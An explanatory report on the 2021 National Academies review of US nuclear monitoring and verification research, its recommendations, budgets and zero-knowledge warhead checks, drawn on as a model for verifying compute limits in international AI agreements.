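# The 2021 National Academies report on nuclear verification as a model for AI verification research

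## What is the 2021 report, and why did Congress ask for it?

The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reviews how well the United States can find out what other countries are doing with nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. Congress ordered the review, and a committee of thirteen specialists carried it out. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the US government on science, released it in April 2021 as an interim report with 17 findings and 16 recommendations.

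The report is about nuclear weapons, but it is also relevant to people who want governments to agree on limits for artificial intelligence. They face a question that nuclear negotiators have faced since the Cold War, which is how each side would know that the other was keeping its word. The tools for finding out can take ten or twenty years to plan and build, and the political opening for a treaty may not last that long. The committee therefore recommended funding research on nuclear verification steadily, whether or not current policy called for it. It offered no opinion on whether the same approach would work for AI.

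### Three terms and two ways of looking

The committee treated monitoring, detection and verification (MDV) as one mission with three parts, which its members defined in National Academies briefing slides. Monitoring means collecting relevant information, including "signatures", the measurable traces an activity leaves behind. Detection means establishing, through analysis, how likely it is that something worrying is happening, and where. Verification means assessing whether a party complies with a treaty, declaration or other obligation.

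A suspected nuclear test shows how monitoring, detection and verification differ. In monitoring, seismic stations record a tremor. In detection, analysts compare the tremor with those that earthquakes produce, look for radioactive gas downwind, and conclude that somebody probably set off an explosion at a particular site. In verification, officials decide whether the explosion broke a promise that the country had made. Analysts can detect a test even if the country made no such promise, but officials then have no breach to find.

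The last step is not purely technical. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, limited its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) to monitoring. It left out verification because it regarded that as mainly a political judgment, to which monitoring contributes evidence.

Monitoring is cooperative when the other state consents to it. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty whose extended term ran to 5 February 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange data and admit each other's inspectors. States can also monitor unilaterally, without needing anyone's permission. The US Air Force has been responsible for detecting nuclear explosions worldwide since 1947. It uses satellites, seismic and underwater sensors, and aircraft that collect gas and particles after a suspected blast.

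Inspections and a country's own intelligence gathering work better together. A treaty may let one party demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but that party often has to rely on its own satellites or intelligence to find a reason for suspicion. What inspectors learn on the ground also helps analysts interpret what they see from a distance. The Defense Science Board panel expected the two to overlap more over time, and the National Academies committee covered both.

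### Four requests from Congress

The events that led to the 2021 report began when defence officials asked a Defense Science Board panel to assess the technologies that future nuclear treaties would need. The panel decided that treaties were only part of the problem and widened its study to the spread of nuclear weapons in general, including to states and groups that would never admit inspectors. It concluded that the methods designed for existing treaties would be inadequate in future. Those methods dealt with missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and easy to identify, whereas future agreements might require inspectors to account for the warheads themselves. The existing methods were also unsuited to small or new weapons programmes.

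The panel recommended a long period of political and technical groundwork before the next major treaty, and adopted the motto "We can't let our treaties get ahead of our monitoring and ..." Its co-chairs, Miriam John and Donald Kerr, added that closing the gaps would take a sustained commitment that "we don't normally do well without a crisis".

In the annual defence act for fiscal 2015, Congress asked the administration for a nuclear verification plan. The plan was to include a road map with funding needs and a division of labour among agencies, a scheme for international cooperation, a research programme, and a description of how departments, laboratories, industry and universities would take part. Congress received a two-page classified response in October 2015. In the act for fiscal 2017, it asked for a "comprehensive and detailed" update, and it received a four-page response in May 2017.

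The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared both documents with what Congress had requested. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (June 2018), the public version of the audit, found that neither document addressed the road map, the cooperation scheme or the research programme. Both addressed who would take part, but without detail. The 2015 plan mostly described an executive committee and its two subcommittees, and the auditors remarked that discussing a process does not amount to having a plan.

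Accounts differ on who was responsible for the two documents. The National Academies committee attributed both to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that funds most US research on nuclear verification. But officials told GAO that staff of the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body for foreign and defence policy, drafted the two-page document, that the State Department drafted the four-page one, and that the Council's staff wanted both kept brief. GAO's account is probably more accurate, since its auditors interviewed officials who had worked on the documents or reviewed them. If so, some of the blame shifts from NNSA to the White House, which wanted the documents short, because NNSA could not have put even a good research plan into a two-page document that someone else was writing.

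In the act for fiscal 2018, Congress complained that the earlier submissions did not reflect the priority of the subject, and demanded a new plan. NNSA wrote this one, which ran to 40 pages. A second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (September 2018), found that it met most of the requirements in detail. However, the plan gave no estimate of costs and funding needs over the next ten years, although Congress had specifically requested one.

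NNSA officials called such an estimate unrealistic. They told GAO that the president's budget covers only five years and that no agency can decide another department's spending outside the normal budget process. They said they had explained this to the congressional committees beforehand. GAO disagreed because Congress had asked for a cost estimate rather than a budget, and the government already published ten-year estimates for maintaining and modernising its nuclear weapons. GAO recommended that NNSA add the figures. NNSA neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it planned no further action.

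Congress then directed the Secretary of Energy, in Section 3136 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019), to seek an independent review from the National Academies. Legislators wanted the review to evaluate existing research and how agencies divided the work, and to identify opportunities for new research, international engagement and the use of commercial technology. They allowed one year and required the Secretary to hand over the findings "without change".

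### The committee and its two reports

Jill Hruby, retired from Sandia National Laboratories, chaired the committee. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, was vice chair. Both soon went on to run the programmes they had been reviewing. On 14 April 2021, five days after the National Academies briefing for Congress on the interim report, the Energy Secretary welcomed President Biden's choice of Hruby to head NNSA. She took office on 26 July, according to the Department of Energy's biographical page, *Jill Hruby*. Hinderstein left the committee in August and became NNSA's deputy administrator for defence nuclear nonproliferation. She was then in charge of the office that the committee had given special attention because it was the largest funder of the research.

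In the preface to the public summary of its final report, the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), the committee was pleased that many of its recommendations had gained support and that the government had recently put more attention and money into future arms control verification. By then, two of the people who had made those recommendations were among the senior officials at NNSA. For anyone hoping to copy the report's success, it is therefore hard to tell how much support the recommendations would have gained through their arguments alone.

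The committee had planned to meet in secure rooms, hear classified briefings and tour laboratories, but COVID-19 ruled that out. Congress wanted at least partial results in time for the fiscal 2022 budget, so the Academies split the study in two and issued an interim report on the first phase. In that phase the members worked entirely by video, finished gathering evidence in two months and had a draft ready for review a month later. They relied on briefings from officials and outside experts and on what they already knew. Hruby wrote in the preface that they could not assess the intelligence agencies, which are important contributors to the work, and that they had to leave out some technical activities they knew about.

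A second phase began in August 2021, and Sallie Ann Keller of the University of Virginia became chair. This time the members met in person, received classified briefings and visited sites. They completed a restricted final report in June 2022, but the classification markings took until January 2023. A public summary followed that year. After seeing the restricted material, the committee reported that it supported the interim findings, and it added a few new ones. This offers some reassurance about the interim report, which was put together in three months, but outsiders can't see the evidence behind the committee's conclusion.

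### The central claim

The committee mainly argued that monitoring, detection and verification should be a higher national priority and receive more support. Its members wrote that capabilities had improved since 2014 but that research had not kept pace with the threat. They particularly stressed continuity, because when funding fluctuates, skilled people leave, total costs rise, and the technology is not ready when it is needed.

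They gave a sustained programme three functions. Stewardship means keeping existing capabilities in working order. Meeting future needs means delivering new tools, for use with or without another state's cooperation, by the time they are needed. Minimising surprise means anticipating new routes to a weapon early enough to develop ways to detect them. These functions depend on one another because a country will be slow to notice a new technique if its scientific base has decayed, and will not know which research to begin now unless it has thought about future threats.

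Some of the National Academies committee's reasons concerned particular countries, such as the growth of North Korea's arsenal and the modernisation of Russia's and China's. Others concerned the limits of observation. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an observer cannot necessarily tell which from the outside. New methods of processing nuclear material may operate on too small a scale for current instruments to detect, and may leave traces that nobody has yet characterised. The committee also warned against assuming that other countries will build weapons as the United States would. Iraq enriched uranium with electromagnetic separators called calutrons because the knowledge and equipment were available. Calutrons were neither efficient nor economical, so an analyst looking only for sensible methods could have missed them.

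There is evidence on the other side, and the committee put some of it in a footnote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has been surprisingly durable, and the cascade of new nuclear states that many people feared has not happened. South Africa gave up its weapons, as did three former Soviet republics that had inherited theirs, while India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them. Since nonproliferation has not steadily collapsed, the case for more spending has to rest on the technology's long lead times and the danger of being caught unprepared, which seems to be the stronger argument.

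In the interim report, the committee called for additional and sustained funding but left the amount for the final report. The plan that GAO had criticised also lacked a funding figure.

### Who does the work

Several parts of the US government share the mission. The National Security Council's staff lead on policy and prepare instructions for negotiators, but they have been less involved in deciding what technology the negotiators will need. The State Department conducts the diplomacy and judges whether other countries are complying. NNSA pays for most of the research, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories do most of it. The Defense Department supplies treaty inspectors and runs the network that detects nuclear explosions, while Homeland Security looks for smuggled material and the intelligence agencies contribute to both research and operations. Two bodies in Vienna also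 do some of the work: the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the organisation preparing for a global ban on nuclear tests runs monitoring stations worldwide. The committee found no inappropriate duplication, but it thought a mission spread across so many organisations required close coordination.

### Compute and AI agreements

An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement might count compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Under such an agreement, the parties, most likely governments, would commit to keeping the development or use of AI within stated limits. The agreement might cap the compute used to train any one model, require developers to declare their largest training runs, or prohibit some kinds of training for a time. Proposals of this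 sort usually have inspectors examine chips and data centres, because chips are easier to track than models. A trained model is a set of files that a person can copy and carry away, and the ideas behind it are even harder to track. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can manufacture. Developers of the largest models need many of them, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. However, counting the chips does not reveal what they are computing, and their owner may have commercial or military reasons for not wanting to show anyone.

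## What did the report say a verification research base needs?

Most of the committee's 16 recommendations are institutional, calling for regular planning, trained people, shared facilities, a way to turn research into working equipment, and better data. Recommendations 7 to 11 deal with specific technical problems, such as monitoring new types of reactor and estimating the size of small underground explosions. Much of the evidence came from the agencies under review, which sometimes disagreed with one another.

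### Planning and an outside board

Officials from several of the agencies that share the mission told the National Academies committee that routine contact kept everyone informed. The committee concluded that this contact relied heavily on personal relationships, which made it fragile. It found no regular process for working out what tools the government would need in 10 to 20 years.

In 2019 an interagency subcommittee issued the closest thing to a national plan, for fiscal 2020 to 2024. The previous edition, from 2012, covered the years only to 2017. The 2019 edition left out the timelines, measures of success and current funding that earlier editions had included, and it did not show which gaps anyone was already trying to close. NNSA's research office planned about six years ahead, a period the committee thought might be too short for early-stage research.

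Agencies disagreed about how well the informal system worked. NNSA's research office and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which trains US treaty inspectors, said the partners understood one another's needs very well. The State Department said its annual list of verification needs had been largely ineffective, because other agencies had their own priorities and nobody kept pushing for the requests. The State Department's account deserves more weight because it was the agency that asked for help and didn't get it.

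In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the National Security Council to set up a permanent planning process and update the national plan every four years, with timelines and measures of success. It also called for an advisory board of outside experts who would look 10 to 20 years ahead or further. The committee reasoned that officials attend to urgent problems first, and that presidential policy changes faster than research can. The government would remain responsible for the plan.

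### Skills, test beds and students

Some of the knowledge that analysts need to recognise a foreign weapons programme comes only from working with similar equipment. The United States shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and the last US-owned uranium enrichment plant in 2013, and the people with hands-on experience are retiring. NNSA officials told the National Academies committee that the country might lose the ability to spot early signs of proliferation. In fiscal 2020, NNSA set up a Nonproliferation Stewardship Program to maintain the necessary facilities, science and staff. The committee wanted NNSA to expand the program where appropriate and to assess the country's capabilities every year, looking at least ten years ahead.

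The committee also wanted more use of test beds, shared facilities where researchers try out verification tools on real or realistic processes. It listed eight, one still in development. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, study the signatures of fuel reprocessing by observing a working reactor and a nearby processing centre. An underground laboratory in Britain hosts a joint US-UK project on detectors for monitoring reactors from a distance. Government agencies can use the test beds for free to collect data, try out equipment before taking it into the field and train staff. Because the agencies test against the same processes, they can also agree on what current tools can do.

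The committee thought NNSA could explain the test beds' purpose better and open them to more universities, companies and foreign partners. It also suggested that NNSA consider outside reviews or red teams, groups that look for weaknesses before an adversary does.

To train new specialists, NNSA funded three university consortia, each with $5 million a year for five years. Over a decade, the consortia supported at least 250 undergraduates and more than 500 graduate students, and more than 115 people went on to jobs in the national laboratories. The committee could not tell whether these numbers were good because it had no clear baseline from before the consortia existed and NNSA had set no targets. NNSA also did not track whether the laboratories took up the universities' research. The committee's support for the consortia therefore rests on its members' judgement rather than measured results.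 It recommended continuing them and adding benchmarks.

NNSA officials said another benefit of the consortia is that members of Congress like to see university money spent in their districts. This may help explain how a small programme keeps its funding.

### Why research stalls

US agencies rate a technology's maturity by readiness level, from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system in operation). Many verification projects reach level 3 or 4, where researchers have shown that an idea works in the laboratory, but never reach level 7 or 8, where a complete system works in realistic conditions. Officials call this gap the "Valley of Death". The National Academies committee cited a 2017 GAO audit of 91 NNSA projects, which found that 33 had produced technology that NNSA passed on to users, and that the users had deployed 17 of these.

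The middle levels are expensive. Engineers have to show that a device survives shock, vibration, heat and damp, and for arms control they must also convince the inspectors and the host country that it is trustworthy. They need access to secure sites and nuclear material, which safety and classification rules make slow to arrange.

The division of budgets could also stall a promising instrument, even when the research and operating agencies both wanted it. NNSA's research office rarely paid for work above level 4 and left the operating agencies to finish development with their own money. The Air Force centre that detects nuclear explosions had little money for this because most of its budget went on operations and maintenance.

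The committee found a better arrangement for technology used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One NNSA office is responsible for developing inventions until the IAEA can accept them. For example, NNSA developed a monitor that continuously measures uranium enrichment and tested it at a commercial plant in the Netherlands. The monitor then became part of the inspection system for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Arms control had no equivalent office. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had done some of this work but moved away from it about four years earlier. In Recommendation 4, the committee asked developers to involve future users from level 3 onwards, and asked the Pentagon to choose an organisation to help set requirements for arms control equipment.

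Some of the technology from the other 58 projects had not reached users because it addressed future needs, so GAO's figures do not mean that those projects were wasted. A programme that prepares for treaties that do not yet exist will always have projects like that, which partly explains the low rate of adoption.

The committee also worried that NNSA was avoiding risk. The research office expected 20 per cent of its projects to miss their readiness goals, but in fiscal 2019 only 6 per cent of its early proliferation detection projects did, and none of its weapons and material security projects did. Its fund for unconventional ideas had about $10 million a year and accepted no more than two proposals from each laboratory in fiscal 2020. Less than 4 per cent of its research spending went to industry, through small-business programmes that Congress required.

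Recommendations 5 and 6 were therefore that NNSA look for ideas beyond the groups it usually works with. An NNSA prize contest on detecting radiation had shown how much outsiders could add. Most algorithms from government scientists relied on traditional physics, whereas almost all those from the public used data science techniques such as machine learning.

### Data

Recommendations 14 to 16 concern information. Commercial satellites could by then distinguish details about 30 centimetres across, and public data was growing fast. The National Academies committee urged agencies to use this material alongside classified sources, partly because they can share it with other countries. But it expected the supply of data to limit what analysts could achieve with machine learning. Researchers were building their methods on plentiful data from US test beds and would later have to apply them where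 data was scarce.

The committee asked NNSA to fund data analysis projects for longer than the usual three years. It also wanted the National Security Council to organise a programme, led by NNSA, to collect, prepare and share data across agencies. It estimated that if this work started early, it might produce results in five years.

### Where the money went

The National Academies published NNSA's own figures for this work, in millions of dollars:

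| Activity | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting explosions from space | 132.3 | 170.3 | +29% |
| Test beds | 61.0 | 91.3 | +50% |
| Detecting weapons development and material production | 58.5 | 70.4 | +20% |
| International safeguards | 52.4 | 56.0 | +7% |
| Weapons and material security | 43.4 | 34.8 | −20% |
| Sensors and data science for general use | 33.7 | 38.0 | +13% |
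| Nuclear verification | 28.8 | 33.2 | +15% |
| Universities | 16.0 | 17.0 | +6% |
| Detecting explosions from the ground | 12.0 | 9.7 | −19% |
| Stewardship | 0 | 22.5 | new |
| **Total** | **438.0** | **543.1** | **+24%** |

The total overstates spending on new technology, because the safeguards and nuclear verification budget lines also fund other work. Space sensors, test beds and stewardship accounted for $91 million of the $105 million increase. Stewardship funding then grew to $60 million in fiscal 2021.

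Arms control received much less funding. The programme for verifying warheads received $5 million a year, under 1 per cent of the total, and the nuclear verification budget that contained it had barely changed since fiscal 2018. NNSA told the committee that it had funded a smaller share of proposals on arms control than on other topics, so researchers had not run out of ideas.

### Recommendation 12

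The National Academies committee asked NNSA, in Recommendation 12, to make arms control verification a "sustained, core element" of its work and to fund it at every readiness level, regardless of which treaties were in force or under negotiation. The committee thought NNSA was instead tackling the problem in stages, and that the hardest stage might never be ready in time.

NNSA had divided its warhead work into three approaches. The baseline approach built on New START and was limited to checking that an object was not a nuclear weapon. The second added ways to confirm that an object was a warhead and to follow it through dismantlement. The third, called the "stretch" approach, used more detailed measurements that could support separate limits on different kinds of warhead. NNSA had funded the baseline work and some of the second approach, but had not started significant work on the third.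 The committee understood why a small budget led to this order, but recommended pursuing all three in parallel where possible. The hardest research could take many years, and negotiators might need the results before NNSA had even started it.

The committee also asked for a test bed dedicated to warhead verification, open to universities, laboratories, companies and foreign partners. Researchers would work there with real and substitute materials, and red teams would try to defeat their equipment. Without a shared facility, anyone comparing rival methods had to rely on demonstrations arranged by the developers. Recommendation 13 added that the United States should develop verification methods jointly with other countries. The United States had worked with Britain, Norway and Sweden, but no lasting programme had included Russia or China, although both would have to trust the equipment used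 under any treaty they joined.

The argument about time is convincing. For example, new detectors for the radioactive gases that leak from underground tests had been in development for ten years and had only just reached about level 6. But the committee did not compare steady funding with a rapid effort once negotiations begin, or estimate how much of the research would be useless because negotiators chose a different kind of treaty. It based its case for continuity on the experience of its members and the people who briefed them. Keeping the warhead programme going risked little money at $5 million a year, but the broader programme the committee wanted would have cost more.

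### What the final report added

The National Academies committee's final report confirmed its earlier recommendations and widened Recommendation 12 to call for steady arms control research "regardless of the international environment". The committee had also learned of several ways in which agencies coordinated their planning, including some it could not assess in 2021. According to the National Academies summary, these still fell short of Recommendation 1, a firmer criticism than the one in the interim report.

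Several new findings in the National Academies summary concern problems that research money alone would not fix. Laws, classification rules, agency habits and technical obstacles prevented organisations from sharing data, and the committee asked the White House to review these barriers and order agencies to remove them where possible. Computer systems and measuring equipment in use were becoming obsolete because agencies put more immediate threats first. The Air Force and NNSA, which share responsibility for detecting nuclear explosions from space, had made too little progress on management problems that the Pentagon's inspector general identified in 2018.

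The committee was impressed by the quality of the research but found much of it "evolutionary versus revolutionary", and it called the research community insular. It thought NNSA made too little use of DARPA and IARPA, the agencies that fund high-risk research for the Pentagon and the intelligence services, and suggested temporarily assigning NNSA staff to them.

### What had happened by late 2026

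NNSA's stewardship programme has grown as the committee hoped. Its budget was $125 million in fiscal 2024 and $162 million in fiscal 2026, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $174.4 million. Most of the requested increase would pay to upgrade a classified computer that models uranium centrifuges. The same document lists four university consortia, one more than in 2021. The committee was not responsible for all of the programme's growth, since the stewardship budget had already more than doubled before the interim report appeared.

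Funding for nuclear verification also rose, from $33.2 million in fiscal 2020 to $73.6 million in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). It then fell to $70.8 million, and the department requested $65.2 million for fiscal 2026. In its fiscal 2027 request, the department merged this budget line with part of the safeguards budget. Funding for the combined category fell from $118.1 million in fiscal 2025 to $102.8 million in fiscal 2026, and the department requested $104 million for fiscal 2027. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

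Nonproliferation as a whole has not become a higher priority. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work, 35 per cent more than the regular budget for the year before. It requested $2.39 billion for nonproliferation, an increase of 1 per cent. That increase is due to counterterrorism, and the core nonproliferation programmes would lose 10 per cent. Programmes to secure nuclear and radioactive material and catch smugglers would be cut the most, while research would gain 1 per cent. Members of Congress have brought up the proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff in hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

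In 2021 the committee described New START as the only remaining bilateral treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, so its expiry in February 2026 created the situation that Recommendation 12 had anticipated. Research has continued. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy said it would stay ready for "potential arms control with Russia, China or others" and develop ways to monitor new kinds of weapons.

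But the department also plans to improve its ability to monitor foreign warhead stockpiles independently, to support intelligence work and warfighting as well as nonproliferation. Such research keeps specialists employed and may help catch a violation. It does less to produce equipment that two rival governments would both trust, which was the harder part of the committee's request.

The budget documents do not show whether the White House has created the planning process or the advisory board, but they do describe work on the warhead test bed. NNSA is refurbishing a test facility for warhead monitoring at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy expected to complete "significant refurbishment" in fiscal 2026, but its fiscal 2027 request lists the same task again. The department says the facility will host tests,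 demonstrations and exercises for future treaties, but does not mention opening it to the universities, companies and foreign partners that the committee wanted to include.

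## How can an inspector check a warhead or a data centre without learning its secrets?

Under past treaties, inspectors did not have to prove that any object was a nuclear warhead. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) explained in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* that negotiators instead counted missiles and bombers as a proxy for the warheads they carried. If an inspector suspected that some other object was a warhead, the host (the country under inspection) had to show only that it was not. The National Academies committee explained that this was enough because, when a treaty caps the number of weapons, a country gains nothing by passing off an ordinary object as a warhead.

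In an absence measurement, an inspector confirms that an object is not a nuclear weapon by placing a radiation detector beside it and checking that the reading is no higher than the natural background. New START inspectors used neutron detectors. The host has no reason to hide the reading, because an object that is not a weapon has no weapon design to reveal. Gamma-ray detectors are less suitable because shielding can block gamma rays, and uranium-235, a common weapons material, emits very few of them.

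Future treaties may cover warheads in storage or require countries to dismantle them. A country that had promised to dismantle 100 warheads might then hand over 100 fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors would need warhead confirmation, a way to show that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. In 2020 Bonin and colleagues wrote that specialists had not agreed on how to do this, or on a measure for comparing the available methods.

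Some agreements could avoid the problem by tracking objects without identifying them. The host could keep a "buddy tag", a token with a motion sensor, in the same building as each warhead it had declared. In a surprise inspection, the number of tags would have to match the number of warheads. Inspectors could find an undeclared warhead this way, but they would still have to take the host's word that the declared ones were real.

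### Attributes and templates

In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the equipment reports whether the object has them. Russia, the United States and the IAEA took this approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. The method is attractive because nobody has to supply a secret object as a standard. However, Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds knows exactly which fakes would pass.

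In the template method, the equipment compares each object with a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This method is harder to fool, and it can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that nobody has removed any plutonium. But the template is secret because it contains information about the warhead's design.

Both methods normally use an information barrier, which shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass and a red one for a fail. The equipment still measures the secret data, so both sides have to trust it. The inspector needs authentication, which is assurance that the green light comes from a genuine measurement and that the equipment has no hidden functions. The host needs the same assurance, plus certification that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets. The host will probably store the equipment between inspections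 and could tamper with it then. Extra components give both sides more to check.

American and British engineers worked on this problem between 2013 and 2019 by designing a monitor to detect plutonium passing through a doorway. They used circuit boards with no hidden inner layers, ensured the unit could be switched on only when fully assembled, and left out software and any means of storing data. The National Academies committee thought the project had made significant progress. But inspectors would also need to detect highly enriched uranium and explosives, and the monitor was not designed for either.

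### A zero-knowledge measurement

Early information barriers relied on electronic encryption, which turned out to be vulnerable to hacking. Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid recording the secret at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a grid of detectors. Some parts of the object block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. In the version published in *Nature* in 2014, the host prevents this by preloading each detector to compensate for the neutrons that the warhead will block, according to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

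Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 100 counts, which is what each detector would register with nothing in the beam. Behind one part of a genuine warhead, the count would be 37. The host keeps that number secret and preloads the detector with the remaining 63. If the object matches, the beam adds about 37 and the inspector reads about 100. Every other detector also reads about 100, so the picture is blank. If the host has substituted an object that gives 52, the detector reads about 115.

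A single reading like this would not be conclusive. Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about 10 when the total is 100, so a genuine warhead would give 115 or more about one time in thirteen. With ten times as many neutrons, the two readings would be about 1,000 and 1,150, a difference of 150, while the typical variation would be only about 32.

The host might also prepare a preload to match the fake, in this case 48 instead of 63. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, which include a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. If the false preload ends up behind the genuine warhead, the detector reads about 85.

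In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculated the odds that a host could escape detection when presenting nine fakes and one reference warhead. A host who prepares nine false preloads and one genuine one has a 1 in 10 chance that every preload lands behind the matching object. Otherwise, the host escapes detection only if the measurement misses the mismatch. If that happens at most 10 per cent of the time, the chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second round with new random choices would reduce this limit to about 4 per cent.

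They also tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. They could confirm that an arrangement of blocks matched without learning what the arrangement was, and detect arrangements that differed significantly. But they tested only one angle and one neutron energy, on objects far simpler than a warhead.

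### Problems with real warheads

The National Academies committee warned that such methods tolerate very little error. If the host does not align the preload exactly with the warhead, the warhead's edges show up in the picture. The methods also assume that all warheads of one type are identical, but manufacturing leaves small differences between them.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, identifies further difficulties. Any failed test reveals part of the preload, and if the neutron source did not work at all, the inspector would see all of it. Small misalignments could also leak information gradually over many inspections, even if every test passed. Philippe and colleagues saw some advantage in leakage, since it might deter a host from cheating. But an honest host could also lose secrets by making a mistake, and so might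 reasonably refuse to take part.

The reference warhead is probably the greater obstacle. The method shows only that objects are alike, and Marleau and colleagues pointed out that they could all be equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors might choose a reference warhead from a deployed missile, because a country is unlikely to deploy fakes, but they would then have to keep track of it between inspections. Princeton University (2016) also listed the safe use of neutron beams on real warheads as an unresolved question.

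### What an AI inspector would need to know

In the July 2025 working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered how inspectors might check the use of thousands of advanced AI chips over several months. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they had run. The host company or government would want to hide its code, training and user data, and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were.

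The host would declare its chips and how it had used them. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the same chips did no other large-scale work, and that there were no large collections of chips elsewhere. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that scientists advising the United Nations thought the amount of compute and the location of data centres might soon be verifiable.

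To protect the host's secrets, inspectors could run their tests in a small data centre that both sides helped to secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, and the host would control what information left the building, perhaps allowing out only a pass or fail result. This arrangement would serve as an information barrier, and both sides would face the familiar problems of authentication and certification.

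### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance. They thought a full version of any one of them could be enough, and that using several would make cheating harder.

| Approach | Maturity in mid-2025 | Research needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Reliable ways to identify a chip's code and data; checks that chips match their designs; secure designs that chipmakers adopt |
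| Network taps | Unproven; the strongest versions need new hardware | Suitable taps; a way to match intercepted data to declared work; jointly secured computers |
| Analog sensors | Unproven, with unsolved technical problems | Tests for faked records; better predictions of a task's computing and power use; sensors; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, but of uncertain reliability | None listed |
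| Staff interviews | Well established elsewhere, but of uncertain reliability | None listed |
| National intelligence | Well established elsewhere, but of uncertain reliability | None listed |

Features built into the chips would give inspectors the most detailed information. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a digitally signed record of the chip's work. With Confidential Computing, the host can make encrypted data available only to an approved program, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined. But researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion. These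 features also rely on digital signatures and encryption. A weakness in the algorithms might let a host forge a chip's records, and a chipmaker might be unable to replace an algorithm fixed in the hardware.

Network taps and analog sensors are separate devices that inspectors could add to existing chips. Taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less than taps between individual chips, which would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware. Nobody had yet worked out how to confirm from such records that a data centre had done only the declared work.

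Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as electricity use. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then check that the declared work accounted for nearly all of it. The estimate is difficult because a chip may use anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have programmed it. The sensors cannot show that the declared work is genuine, so inspectors would also have to rerun some of it.

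The other three approaches depend on people, and a large AI project involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The host could send employees to regular private meetings with inspectors, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Inspectors could also interview staff on an agreed range of subjects, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the host's help. Little of this requires new technology. However, a government might confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about it.

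### Checking a random sample

Inspectors could divide a training run into segments, rerun a random sample of them and compare the results with the host's records. Rerunning all of the host's work would take about as much computation as doing it the first time.

Suppose the host has misdeclared 1 per cent of the segments. Each check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a correctly declared segment. The chance that 300 checks all miss the misdeclared ones is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300.

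This calculation assumes that the host has declared every segment and that each check is reliable. If each check detected a false segment only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 91 per cent. Sampling is also much less likely to detect small violations. If the host had misdeclared only 0.1 per cent of the segments, 300 checks would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent.

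The assumption that each check is reliable is harder to satisfy. Even when a host is honest, a rerun can give slightly different results because of the hardware. If inspectors allow too little variation, they will accuse honest hosts, and if they allow too much, they leave room for cheating. A dishonest host might also produce false records that pass the rerun. Baker and colleagues listed extra tests to prevent this, but said it was unclear which would be sufficient.

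### How far the comparison goes

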